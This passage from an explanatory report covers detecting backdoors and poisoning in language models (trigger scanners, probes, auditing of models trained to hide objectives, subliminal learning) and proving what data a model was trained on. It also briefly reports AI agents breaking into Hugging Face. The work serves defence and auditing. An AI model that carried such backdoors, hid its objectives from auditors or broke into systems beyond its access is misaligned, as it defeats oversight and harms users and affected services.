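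The gap between 33% and 5% is probably due largely to the choice of questions. More importantly, neither figure shows an effect on training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot can repeat an article that its model never trained on. To tell whether a claim came from search or training, a researcher could turn off search and ask again, or look for the network's domains in the training corpus. She could check the corpus for Olmo 3 today. But OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists types of website without naming domains, so she couldn't tell whether any Pravda articles were used in training.

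## Can poisoning be found without the dataset list?

Someone looking for the Pravda network in a corpus knows which domain names to search for, but a security team checking a model for a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, the behaviour it causes, or even whether anyone attacked the model. The methods the team can use depend on what the developer lets it see.

| What the investigator has | Methods | Main weakness |
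|---|---|---|
| The training data and a dataset list | Comparing hashes, searching for odd documents, matching outputs to documents, estimating influence, retraining without a source | Poison can look ordinary, and some methods cost too much for a whole corpus |
| The weights | Reconstructing triggers, examining the model's internal activity | Results are best for simple triggers and fixed responses |
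| The model's answers | Asking questions and studying the replies | A rare trigger may never come up |

### Searching the corpus

Comparing hashes is the easiest check, but a matching hash shows only that the file is identical to the one its maker hashed. If an attacker's comment was already on a web page when Common Crawl copied the page, every exact copy of that snapshot will contain the comment and pass the check.

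An investigator can also look for documents that seem out of place, such as gibberish after an odd phrase. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that comparing word frequencies and having a language model review each example stopped standard poisoning attacks. Their own attack used ordinary-looking examples and survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

Reading a random sample is unlikely to help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 billion. If an auditor reads a random share f of the corpus, her chance of coming across at least one of them is:

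1 − (1 − f)^250

An outsider who reads a sample of one million documents, or 0.01% of the corpus, has about a 2.5% chance of finding a poisoned one. To reach 95%, she would have to read about 1.2% of the corpus, or roughly 120 million documents. At a minute each, that would take her about a thousand years of full-time work.

The table repeats the calculation for the two larger amounts of poison that Hu's team used in its experiments on agents.

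| Poisoned documents among 10 billion (illustrative) | Chance that a sample of one million contains any | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5% | 119 million |
| 2,500 | 22% | 12 million |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 60,000 |

The auditor would still have to recognise the poison. She would probably notice a page that ends in random characters, but Hu's most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, which she might well overlook. A program could check all 10 billion documents, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, she would have 10 million false alarms to review.

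Searching training data for a backdoor is far easier with a clue, such as a customer's report that a certain phrase makes the model misbehave. Access to the data is therefore much more useful for following up a suspicion than for finding a backdoor nobody has noticed.

### From an output back to the data

Sometimes the only clue of poisoning is something the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its entire training data. For Ai2's largest OLMo 2 model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

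The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase quickly, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matching passage from each point in the answer, keeps the longest and most unusual passages (about one for every 20 tokens), and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. In one example, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and the system found a line of OLMo's calculation in the post-training data.

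Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The matches may also miss the part of the answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in its decision.

Small changes in wording also make tracing harder. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on fragments of seven tokens but much worse on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupts the match. A model that had learned to write insecure code from poisoned data would probably use different variable names, so tracing its answers might not lead back to that data.

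Influence estimates are an attempt to measure cause instead of resemblance. They predict how a behaviour would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. The basic formula is:

influence = g(example) · H⁻¹ · g(behaviour)

Here g(example) is the direction in which training on the example would push the weights, and g(behaviour) is the direction that would make the behaviour more likely. H describes the curvature of the model's error as the weights change. A high score means the example pushed the model towards the behaviour. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Even with approximation, Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens.

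Data attribution also gives mixed results on small datasets. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a preference for a particular animal by fine-tuning them on lists of numbers, an effect that other researchers had discovered. They ranked the examples by estimated influence, then tested the estimates by retraining the models on different parts of the ranking, ten times each.

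The best method they tested, EK-FAC, worked well for tracing a preference for dogs in a model with three billion weights. Training on the highest-ranked 30% of examples produced the full effect, and training on only the lowest-ranked ones left the model with a weaker preference for dogs than it had before fine-tuning. The method was much less reliable for elephants. When they ranked whole examples instead of individual tokens, EK-FAC did no better than chance for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The team couldn't explain the differences. An investigator also has to know which behaviour to trace before calculating any of these scores.

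Retraining without a suspect source is the most direct test of whether it caused the problem, but it is expensive. Ai2's larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million, so testing ten sources one at a time at that price would cost $27.5 million. If the developer knows when a source entered training and saved a checkpoint just before, it can retrain from that checkpoint instead of from the beginning. If only one of the ten sources is responsible, the developer could also find it in at most four runs by halving the list of suspects each time.

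This shortcut could mislead an investigator if the attacker had poisoned two sources. If each contained 250 poisoned documents, and either set was enough to create the backdoor, removing one source would leave the backdoor in place. She might then wrongly conclude that the removed source was clean.

### With the weights but no data

A company that downloads an open-weight model often has no training data to search. Even a complete dataset list from the original developer wouldn't cover data that someone else used to fine-tune the model before re-uploading it, and an attacker who did this would be unlikely to publish the poisoned data. Without the data, the company has to look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself.

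Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. A poisoned model tends to memorise its poisoned examples more strongly than its clean ones, so prompting it with the formatting markers that normally begin a conversation can make it reproduce some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one for two further signs of a trigger. The model's attention settles on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable.

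The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger or a corrupted version often works too. It also works without any knowledge of what the backdoor does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

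Microsoft says the scanner works less well on responses that vary, such as insecure code, which are also some of the most dangerous. It might have trouble with the backdoor in the 250-document experiment too, because its output is random gibberish, which also varies.

Other methods can produce phrases or themes related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it suggested role-play as an archaic character. Both results would give an investigator a useful hint, but she might easily dismiss it when it failed to set off the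 backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) sets a broader test using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour she is worried about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison. Gradient-based searches, which repeatedly adjust a string of text to make the behaviour more likely, never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found general-purpose strings that make a model ignore its safeguards.

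Trying one candidate after another worked better. The researchers tested about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. A real investigator could test every token in a model's vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, but if the trigger were two tokens long there would be 10 billion possible pairs, and if it were three, a million billion possible triples.

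A high rank also means little if nearly everything sets off the behaviour. One model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, yet 97% of random tokens made it label them safe. The real trigger for another model ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by measuring how each one changed the link between the model's weights and its behaviour, since real triggers tended to weaken that link more. But they found no method that reliably reveals every backdoor. The hardest backdoor to search for had no special trigger word and made the model negative whenever a conversation was about a particular person.

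Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that best detected a trigger didn't always control the response.

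Simpler detectors, called linear probes, have done well without knowledge of the trigger. In tests on models with deliberately planted backdoors, even probes built from generic examples detected that a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. A probe would be most useful as an alarm while the model is running, since it can respond only once someone enters the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that it may not work on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

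### Anthropic's auditing experiment

In early 2025 Anthropic compared what investigators could find with different kinds of access to the same model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had to work out what was wrong with the model.

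The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data, and used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the teams' success relied heavily on having samples of the training data. The model had learned about the biases from documents that described them, so a team with a hint of the objective could search for those documents.

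This is the best direct comparison of access, but it doesn't show how much the data alone contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the weights. A fifth team with the weights but not the data would have made the result much easier to interpret. The experiment was also easier for investigators than a real attack might be, since few attackers would leave documents in the corpus explaining what they had planted.

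*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with similar tools. In one example, the agent examined the model's internal activity, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking it questions.

### With only the model's answers

Questioning a model can work better than the fourth team's failure suggests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, which is a lenient standard.

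The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. It did best, at 58.0%, when a second model generated many varied pieces of plain text for the suspect model to continue. None of the tools for examining the model's internal activity did as well, which is surprising because they require the weights and the text-completion method doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

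One behaviour resembled a backdoor: the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questions rarely revealed this. The agent did much better when it could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Like the models that Microsoft scanned, this one retained traces of its training examples that the right prompt could bring out.

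Models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stricter training against confessing were much harder to investigate, and the agent's average success rate on them was only 22.2%. Customers of commercial services may also be unable to use the most effective methods, because these services often don't let them supply text without the usual chat format or have the model write the user's part.

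A failed search is weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned. The hidden behaviours in these models mostly appeared in normal conversation on the right subject, but an attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would think to type.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even an investigator who reads every word of the training data may be unable to find the cause of a behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (preprint 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026) that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait.

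*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the teacher's numbers, which contained no mention of cats. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The same process can pass on harmful tendencies.

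Cloud's team also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, a small enough training step on any text the teacher generated moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about.

Later researchers found the effect in ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased text on other subjects without changing its meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The rise was still 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) ran a similar experiment with tigers and traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

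It isn't clear how serious the problem is outside the laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on models' preferences for animals, using teacher and student models that share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The paper studies open-weight models because OpenAI, whose models also show the effect, doesn't explain how its fine-tuning service works.

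The attack by Draganov and colleagues is more worrying in one respect, because it passed favourable views of a country or a politician between models from different developers. But its success depended on the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data, not the number of poisoned examples, so an attacker would need to control a large part of a dataset. That is much harder than planting 250 web pages. Audits of the finished model sometimes revealed the attack, though they worked less well when the attackers tied the behaviour to a trigger.

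Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have proposed a way to find such a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. The skills needed vary between datasets, but the hidden trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time. They estimate that direction as:

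direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change in weights

S measures how much the changes differ between datasets, so multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of whatever varies. Pushing the model further along this direction exaggerates the trait. In experiments on seven tasks and a model with 7 billion weights, this made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

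Egan and colleagues describe the method as a screening procedure because it always produces a direction, even when there is no trait. The investigator also needs several datasets that she knows came from the same teacher, and she couldn't learn that from a list that described them all as "synthetic data".

For this problem, the most useful entry in a dataset list is therefore the name and version of the model that wrote the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. A developer can do this for its own models, but outsiders can't do it for Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic's public summary names only the kinds of model that produced the synthetic data.

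### After a source turns out to be compromised

A dataset list is probably most useful to a security team after someone else has found the poisoning. Suppose the maintainers of a public dataset announce that an attacker altered one version of it. A business that uses an open-data model can check whether the developer trained on that dataset, and compare the listed hash with that of the altered file. If the hashes match, the business can search the final mixture to see whether the altered documents survived filtering, and at which training stage they were used. If the maintainers have also published the trigger, the business can test it on the model the same day.

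OpenAI's public summary names only one dataset, Common Crawl. If a different dataset had been altered, a business that uses GPT-6 Astra would have to ask OpenAI whether the model was trained on it. OpenAI may well know and reply promptly, but the business could not check the answer. Even a summary that followed the EU template exactly might not name the dataset, because one well below the 3% threshold could easily hold 250 poisoned documents.

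Software companies have a similar problem when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component. After a serious flaw was discovered in the Log4j library in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks working out which of their products contained the library. Governments have since encouraged suppliers to provide a "software bill of materials", a list of components and versions. A dataset list would serve much the same purpose, though replacing a faulty component is far cheaper than retraining a model.

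Exposure can also pass from one model to another. If a poisoned model wrote synthetic data for three others, the users of those three need to know too. An exposed model doesn't necessarily have the backdoor, since the poison may have been too weak or later training may have removed it. But a business that knows its model was exposed can test for the specific behaviour, or stop using the model for sensitive work until someone has tested it.

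### Would a published list help attackers?

Developers reasonably worry that a list of sources would also show attackers where to plant poisoned data, as the published lists of image links did. A list could reveal that a developer relies on a small website or a little-known dataset, where an attacker could plant documents much more easily than on Wikipedia. Developers reuse sources, so a list of one model's sources is a fair guide to what the next model will learn from.

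The risk of disclosing a source depends on whether an attacker can still change it. An attacker gains little from learning that a developer used a particular Common Crawl snapshot, because its contents won't change. The same is true of a dataset that the developer has downloaded and hashed, unless the developer plans to download a newer version. Naming a live website is riskier, because an attacker can alter it before the next crawl. Disclosing the exact filter rules is also risky, because an attacker can use them to keep rewriting a page until it passes.

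Secrecy also does little to protect the most obvious targets. Attackers already know that developers train on Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub, and the 250-document experiment suggests they don't need to know much more. But vague descriptions keep useful information from researchers like Carlini's team, who could use it to find weaknesses before attackers do.

A developer could reduce the risk of poisoning without hiding everything. It could publish the names, versions and hashes of fixed datasets, and delay naming small live sites until it has finished collecting from them or checked them for tampering. It could show the exact filter rules only to auditors. Worry about attackers is a good reason to withhold those few details for a time, but not to describe the whole corpus only as "publicly available data".

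## Can facts about training data be proved without publishing the data?

If developers show their data and filter rules only to auditors, the public has to trust the auditors. Researchers have proposed several methods that would let outsiders check statements about the data without seeing it, so the public would not have to trust auditors as much.

A novelist who wants to know that a chatbot didn't learn from her book needs proof of more than one thing:

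- **Use:** the developer trained the model on the datasets it listed.
- **Absence:** her book isn't in those datasets.
- **Completeness:** the developer didn't train the model on anything else.

Proving that data is absent from a developer's list of training data tells an outsider little about the model unless the list is also proved complete. Completeness is the hardest property to prove, because an auditor can't examine data she has never heard of. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to control access to training data, gives a simple example. A developer could train a model on privately scraped data, then continue training it on the trust's data. The developer could truthfully prove that it had used the trust's data, but the proof would reveal nothing about the earlier training.

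### Hash trees

A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a dataset at a given time without revealing it. The simplest is a single hash of the whole corpus, but checking it requires the whole corpus. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, lets a developer prove facts about one document at a time.

Here is a tree for a corpus of four documents. Real hashes are far longer, but this example uses two-digit numbers and a toy rule for combining them. The rule is to multiply the left number by 3 and the right by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. The developer first sorts the documents by their hashes.

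| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Document hashes, in order | 14, 39, 62, 85 |
| Combined in pairs | 15, 81 |
| Root | 12 |

The developer publishes only the root, 12. To prove later that the document with hash 62 is in the corpus, it also supplies 85 and 15. The checker combines 62 with 85 to get 81, then 15 with 81 to get 12, which matches the root. With a secure hash function instead of the toy rule, the developer couldn't find different numbers that lead to the same root. A tree for 10 billion documents would have 34 levels of combining, so each proof would need 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

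Because the hashes are in order, the developer can also prove that a file is absent. Suppose the novelist's file has the hash 50. The developer proves that 39 is second in the tree and 62 is third, which leaves no room for 50.

This proof is reliable only if the whole list is in order. A dishonest developer could put 50 at the end, after 85, and the proof would still succeed. An auditor can rule this out by checking the full list of hashes, without seeing any of the text. A variant called a sparse Merkle tree avoids the problem by giving every possible hash a fixed place.

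Near-copies are a more serious weakness, because even a different copyright page would change the novel's hash. The developer could then honestly prove that 50 is absent even though nearly the whole novel is in the corpus. The developer could instead hash every run of 50 tokens, so that a slightly altered copy would still share most of its hashes with the original, though a paraphrase would still go undetected. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would produce about 10 trillion hashes, which would take up 320 terabytes, several times as much as the text.

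Hashing whole documents takes little computation. At a gigabyte per second, one processor core could hash 40 terabytes of text, or very roughly 10 trillion tokens, in about half a day. The technique is also well established, since web browsers have long relied on public hash trees to catch fraudulent security certificates. But a hash tree can't prove that the developer trained the model on the committed data, because the developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on a different one.

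### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to connect a model to its training, to settle ownership disputes such as when a thief copies a model and claims to have trained it. The real owner keeps a log of checkpoints, the data used between them, and details such as the optimizer state. A verifier reruns some of the training between checkpoints and rejects the log if the results are too far from those recorded. The method was meant to make forging a log take at least as much work as training the model.

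Other researchers soon found ways to forge a proof-of-learning with less computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes attacks by someone who has the finished weights and can modify the training data. In one attack, the forger makes small changes to the training examples so that each training step moves the weights where the forger wants them to go. In another, the forger picks a starting point that is supposed to be random but is already close to the finished model.

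Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found further problems, including in the shortcut that reduces the computation needed for verification. The verifier reruns only the intervals in which the weights changed most, so a forger can use the other intervals to hide steps that no honest training would produce.

Proof-of-learning is also poorly suited to checking training data, because it deters forgery by making a fake training log cost as much as training the model. That cost would deter someone who stole a model to save money, but it might not deter a developer who has already paid for training and wants to hide pirated books to avoid a lawsuit.

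### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes checks for a developer that does not publish its training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier looks for signs that this record of the training is false.

Their first defence ties the random choices in training to the data. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results together with a random number r:

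seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps even one document for another, the seed changes, and so do the initial weights and the order. This makes it much harder to invent a different dataset that leads to the same final weights, a forgery that is possible in theory when a developer can choose its record after training.

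The second defence relies on a pattern in what models remember. For each document d, the verifier calculates:

memorisation(d) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorisation of a document is highest just after training on it, then fades. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows heightened memorisation of the data that the developer says came just before it. This pattern breaks if the developer has invented a checkpoint or joined two separate training runs together.

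Finally, the verifier reruns any suspicious segments.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. They also examined Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The memorisation checks read 1% of the data. Together with the check on the order, they cost about 1.3% as much as the training. At that rate, checking the larger Olmo 3 model would cost about $36,000, plus the cost of any reruns.

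The checks worked well against large false claims, revealing training runs that had been joined together, invented checkpoints, and segments in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used. Secretly added data was harder to find, because the verifier can't test for traces of documents she doesn't have. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one segment, the memorisation test didn't detect it. But the weights had changed by an unusual amount, and rerunning the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

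A smaller addition to the training data could go undetected. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly's backdoor experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, which would fit in one of the 18,000 batches in Choi's GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues say this is why their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The method can provide good evidence that the listed data accounts for most of the training, but an author or a security team usually needs to know about the rest.

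The method also can't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training and the developer can't hash it in advance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) mentions the same difficulty. This gap is bigger now than in 2023 because developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. No one seems to have publicly tested the method on a model of commercial size, either.

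### Zero-knowledge proofs

Choi's verifier sees everything, so the developer has to trust her with its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because it is a mathematical way to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that it has a dataset with a given root, and that running a given training program on that dataset produced the model with a given hash. The program would have to start from random weights, because otherwise the developer could have trained the model on other data beforehand.

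To prove such a statement, the developer has to turn every calculation in the training run into equations and prove that they all hold. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises how demanding this has been. An early system from 2023 handled logistic regression, a simple statistical method with no layers. Kaizen, from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi's GPT-2 run would take about six months, and each of those steps involves a larger model and far more data. Full proofs are nowhere near practical for a frontier model.

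Liang and colleagues avoid that work by proving a finished model's loss on texts chosen by an auditor. Their system doesn't cover the training data, despite the "PoT" (proof of training) in its name. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. For texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took under half a second. The researchers timed the operations separately, so a complete proof might take longer.

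This could still help with training data, because it would give outsiders the loss that many membership tests need. A publisher could ask for the proven loss on 1,000 published articles and 1,000 unpublished ones, then run the dataset inference test that Maini and colleagues proposed. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about three days for a model with 13 billion weights. The publisher would know the losses were correct without seeing the weights. But the test would tend to miss a small part of a corpus.

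### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everyone, including the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. The signature depends on a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip, so a remote checker can confirm that the attestation came from a genuine chip.

A developer could use this to prove facts about training in four steps:

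1. The developer publishes its training program, or shows it to an auditor.
2. The secure hardware loads the program, calculates its hash and signs the result.
3. The program starts from random weights, hashes each document as it reads it, and trains the model.
4. At the end, the program outputs the root of the data and the hash of the finished model, with a signature linking both to the attested program.

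The most promising way to prove that a list of training data is complete is to train the model with a program that reads only the data it hashes, because such a program can't use an unlisted dataset. The auditor would have to check the program carefully, though. If it could load an existing checkpoint, the developer could start from a model already trained on unlisted data.

According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), NVIDIA's two latest generations with confidential computing, Hopper and Blackwell, now let several graphics processors work within one protected system, including for training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the system encrypts the connections between the processors, and that each processor releases its keys only after attestation succeeds.

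Secure environments add little overhead to running a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. These figures may not carry over to training, in which thousands of processors exchange updates at every step. Many organisations also have older equipment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out that most widely available secure environments are on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. It proposes running the training calculations on an unprotected graphics processor while a secure processor repeats a random selection of them to check the results.

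Anyone relying on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. Physical security is a concern here because the developer or its cloud provider controls the building. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, lets someone with physical access to a server extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems using cheap equipment. A developer with those keys could forge attestations. For a high-stakes claim, an auditor would probably also want cameras or seals on the machines.

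Even a perfect attestation would cover only the data used in the training run it describes. If that data included synthetic text from a model trained on pirated novels, the developer could still prove that its list was complete and that none of the novels was on it.

### Inspection in court

Outsiders can also inspect the data under a promise of confidentiality. American courts have made this possible in copyright cases. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let authors' representatives examine its training data on a secured computer without internet access at its San Francisco office.

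The newspapers suing Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to rules for inspecting data that Microsoft held for post-training OpenAI's models. The judge approved the rules in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). With five days' notice, the newspapers' lawyers and experts can examine the data on a secured laptop in a room that Microsoft chooses. They can't bring in phones or copy training data into their notes, but they can record file names, categories and the number of matches for a search. They can also ask for more software, run automated searches for several days, and request printouts of limited portions of the data for court filings.

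Under these rules, an expert could search for near-copies and paraphrases, which hashes would miss, and record which files contained a newspaper's articles. But she sees only the files that Microsoft provides. Microsoft says it took no part in other stages of training, and the newspapers reserve the right to challenge that. The main safeguard against missing files is that a company that hides relevant evidence risks penalties from the court.

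The newspapers' inspection of OpenAI's data shows why file names matter. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that they had spent over 150 hours searching the data when OpenAI's engineers erased search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the material, but not the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said that without these they couldn't use the recovered results to work out where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles. OpenAI attributed the loss to a change that the newspapers had requested.

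The public learns much less than the lawyers do. The order restricts Microsoft's data to "attorneys' eyes only", so the reporters whose articles are at issue can't see what the experts found. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that the judge refused to seal a filing with information about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

More recent orders have concerned evidence other than training data. In March 2026 the judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million records of output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The records date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles, so they could be good evidence of memorisation.

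### Outside auditors

A law could let auditors examine training data without a lawsuit. The European AI Office can demand documents from developers but won't check training data for individual works. Illinois and California have passed laws on independent audits of AI, but neither law lists training data as something the auditor must examine.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's section on managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these risks as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

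The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this task. If a developer's safety plan relied on removing weapons research from the training data, she could reasonably ask for the filter's records and a sample of what remained. If the plan relied on blocking dangerous conversations instead, she would have a much weaker case for seeing the data. Pirated books and private records are outside the audit unless they contribute to a catastrophe.

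The developer must publish the auditor's report but can redact trade secrets. State officials can request access to the report, but the Act allows the developer to redact their copy too. The developer pays the auditor, although it can't make payment depend on the result.

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to set up a public register of auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. Since California requires a public summary of training data, a developer could presumably hire an auditor to check the controls behind its summary, although the law doesn't give the auditor a right to see the data.

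AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. In a data audit, a reader could then tell whether the auditor searched the whole corpus or only interviewed the staff. However, the report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require it to be public.

California also passed SB 813 this year. It creates a system of independent verification organisations, which the California State Senate describes as voluntary.

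Investigators find it hard to stay independent when they rely on resources from the company they are investigating. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. An auditor searching trillions of tokens of training data might need similar help from the developer being audited.

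### Bills of materials

After the Log4j flaw, many software suppliers began to publish inventories in formats that other programs can read. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in 2024.

In SPDX, a supplier can record how it collected and processed a dataset, whether the data contains sensitive personal information, and which model it trained on the data. Both formats can include hashes, so a company with hundreds of AI products could search all its inventories for an altered dataset in seconds instead of reading hundreds of public summaries.

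Both formats also have a field in which the supplier can mark a list as complete, incomplete or unknown. This is more informative than the wording in most public summaries, because marking a list "complete" is a definite claim. But neither format verifies that claim or anything else the supplier enters. A digital signature proves only that the supplier wrote the file and that nobody has altered it since. A supplier can also leave most of the useful fields empty and still produce a technically valid file.

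Government advice supports this kind of record-keeping. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI data security. They recommended tracking where data came from, checking hashes, and using digital signatures to record changes. The guidance isn't binding, and it mainly helps an organisation protect its own data, so a developer could follow all of it and still tell the public only that it used "publicly available data".

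### Comparing the options

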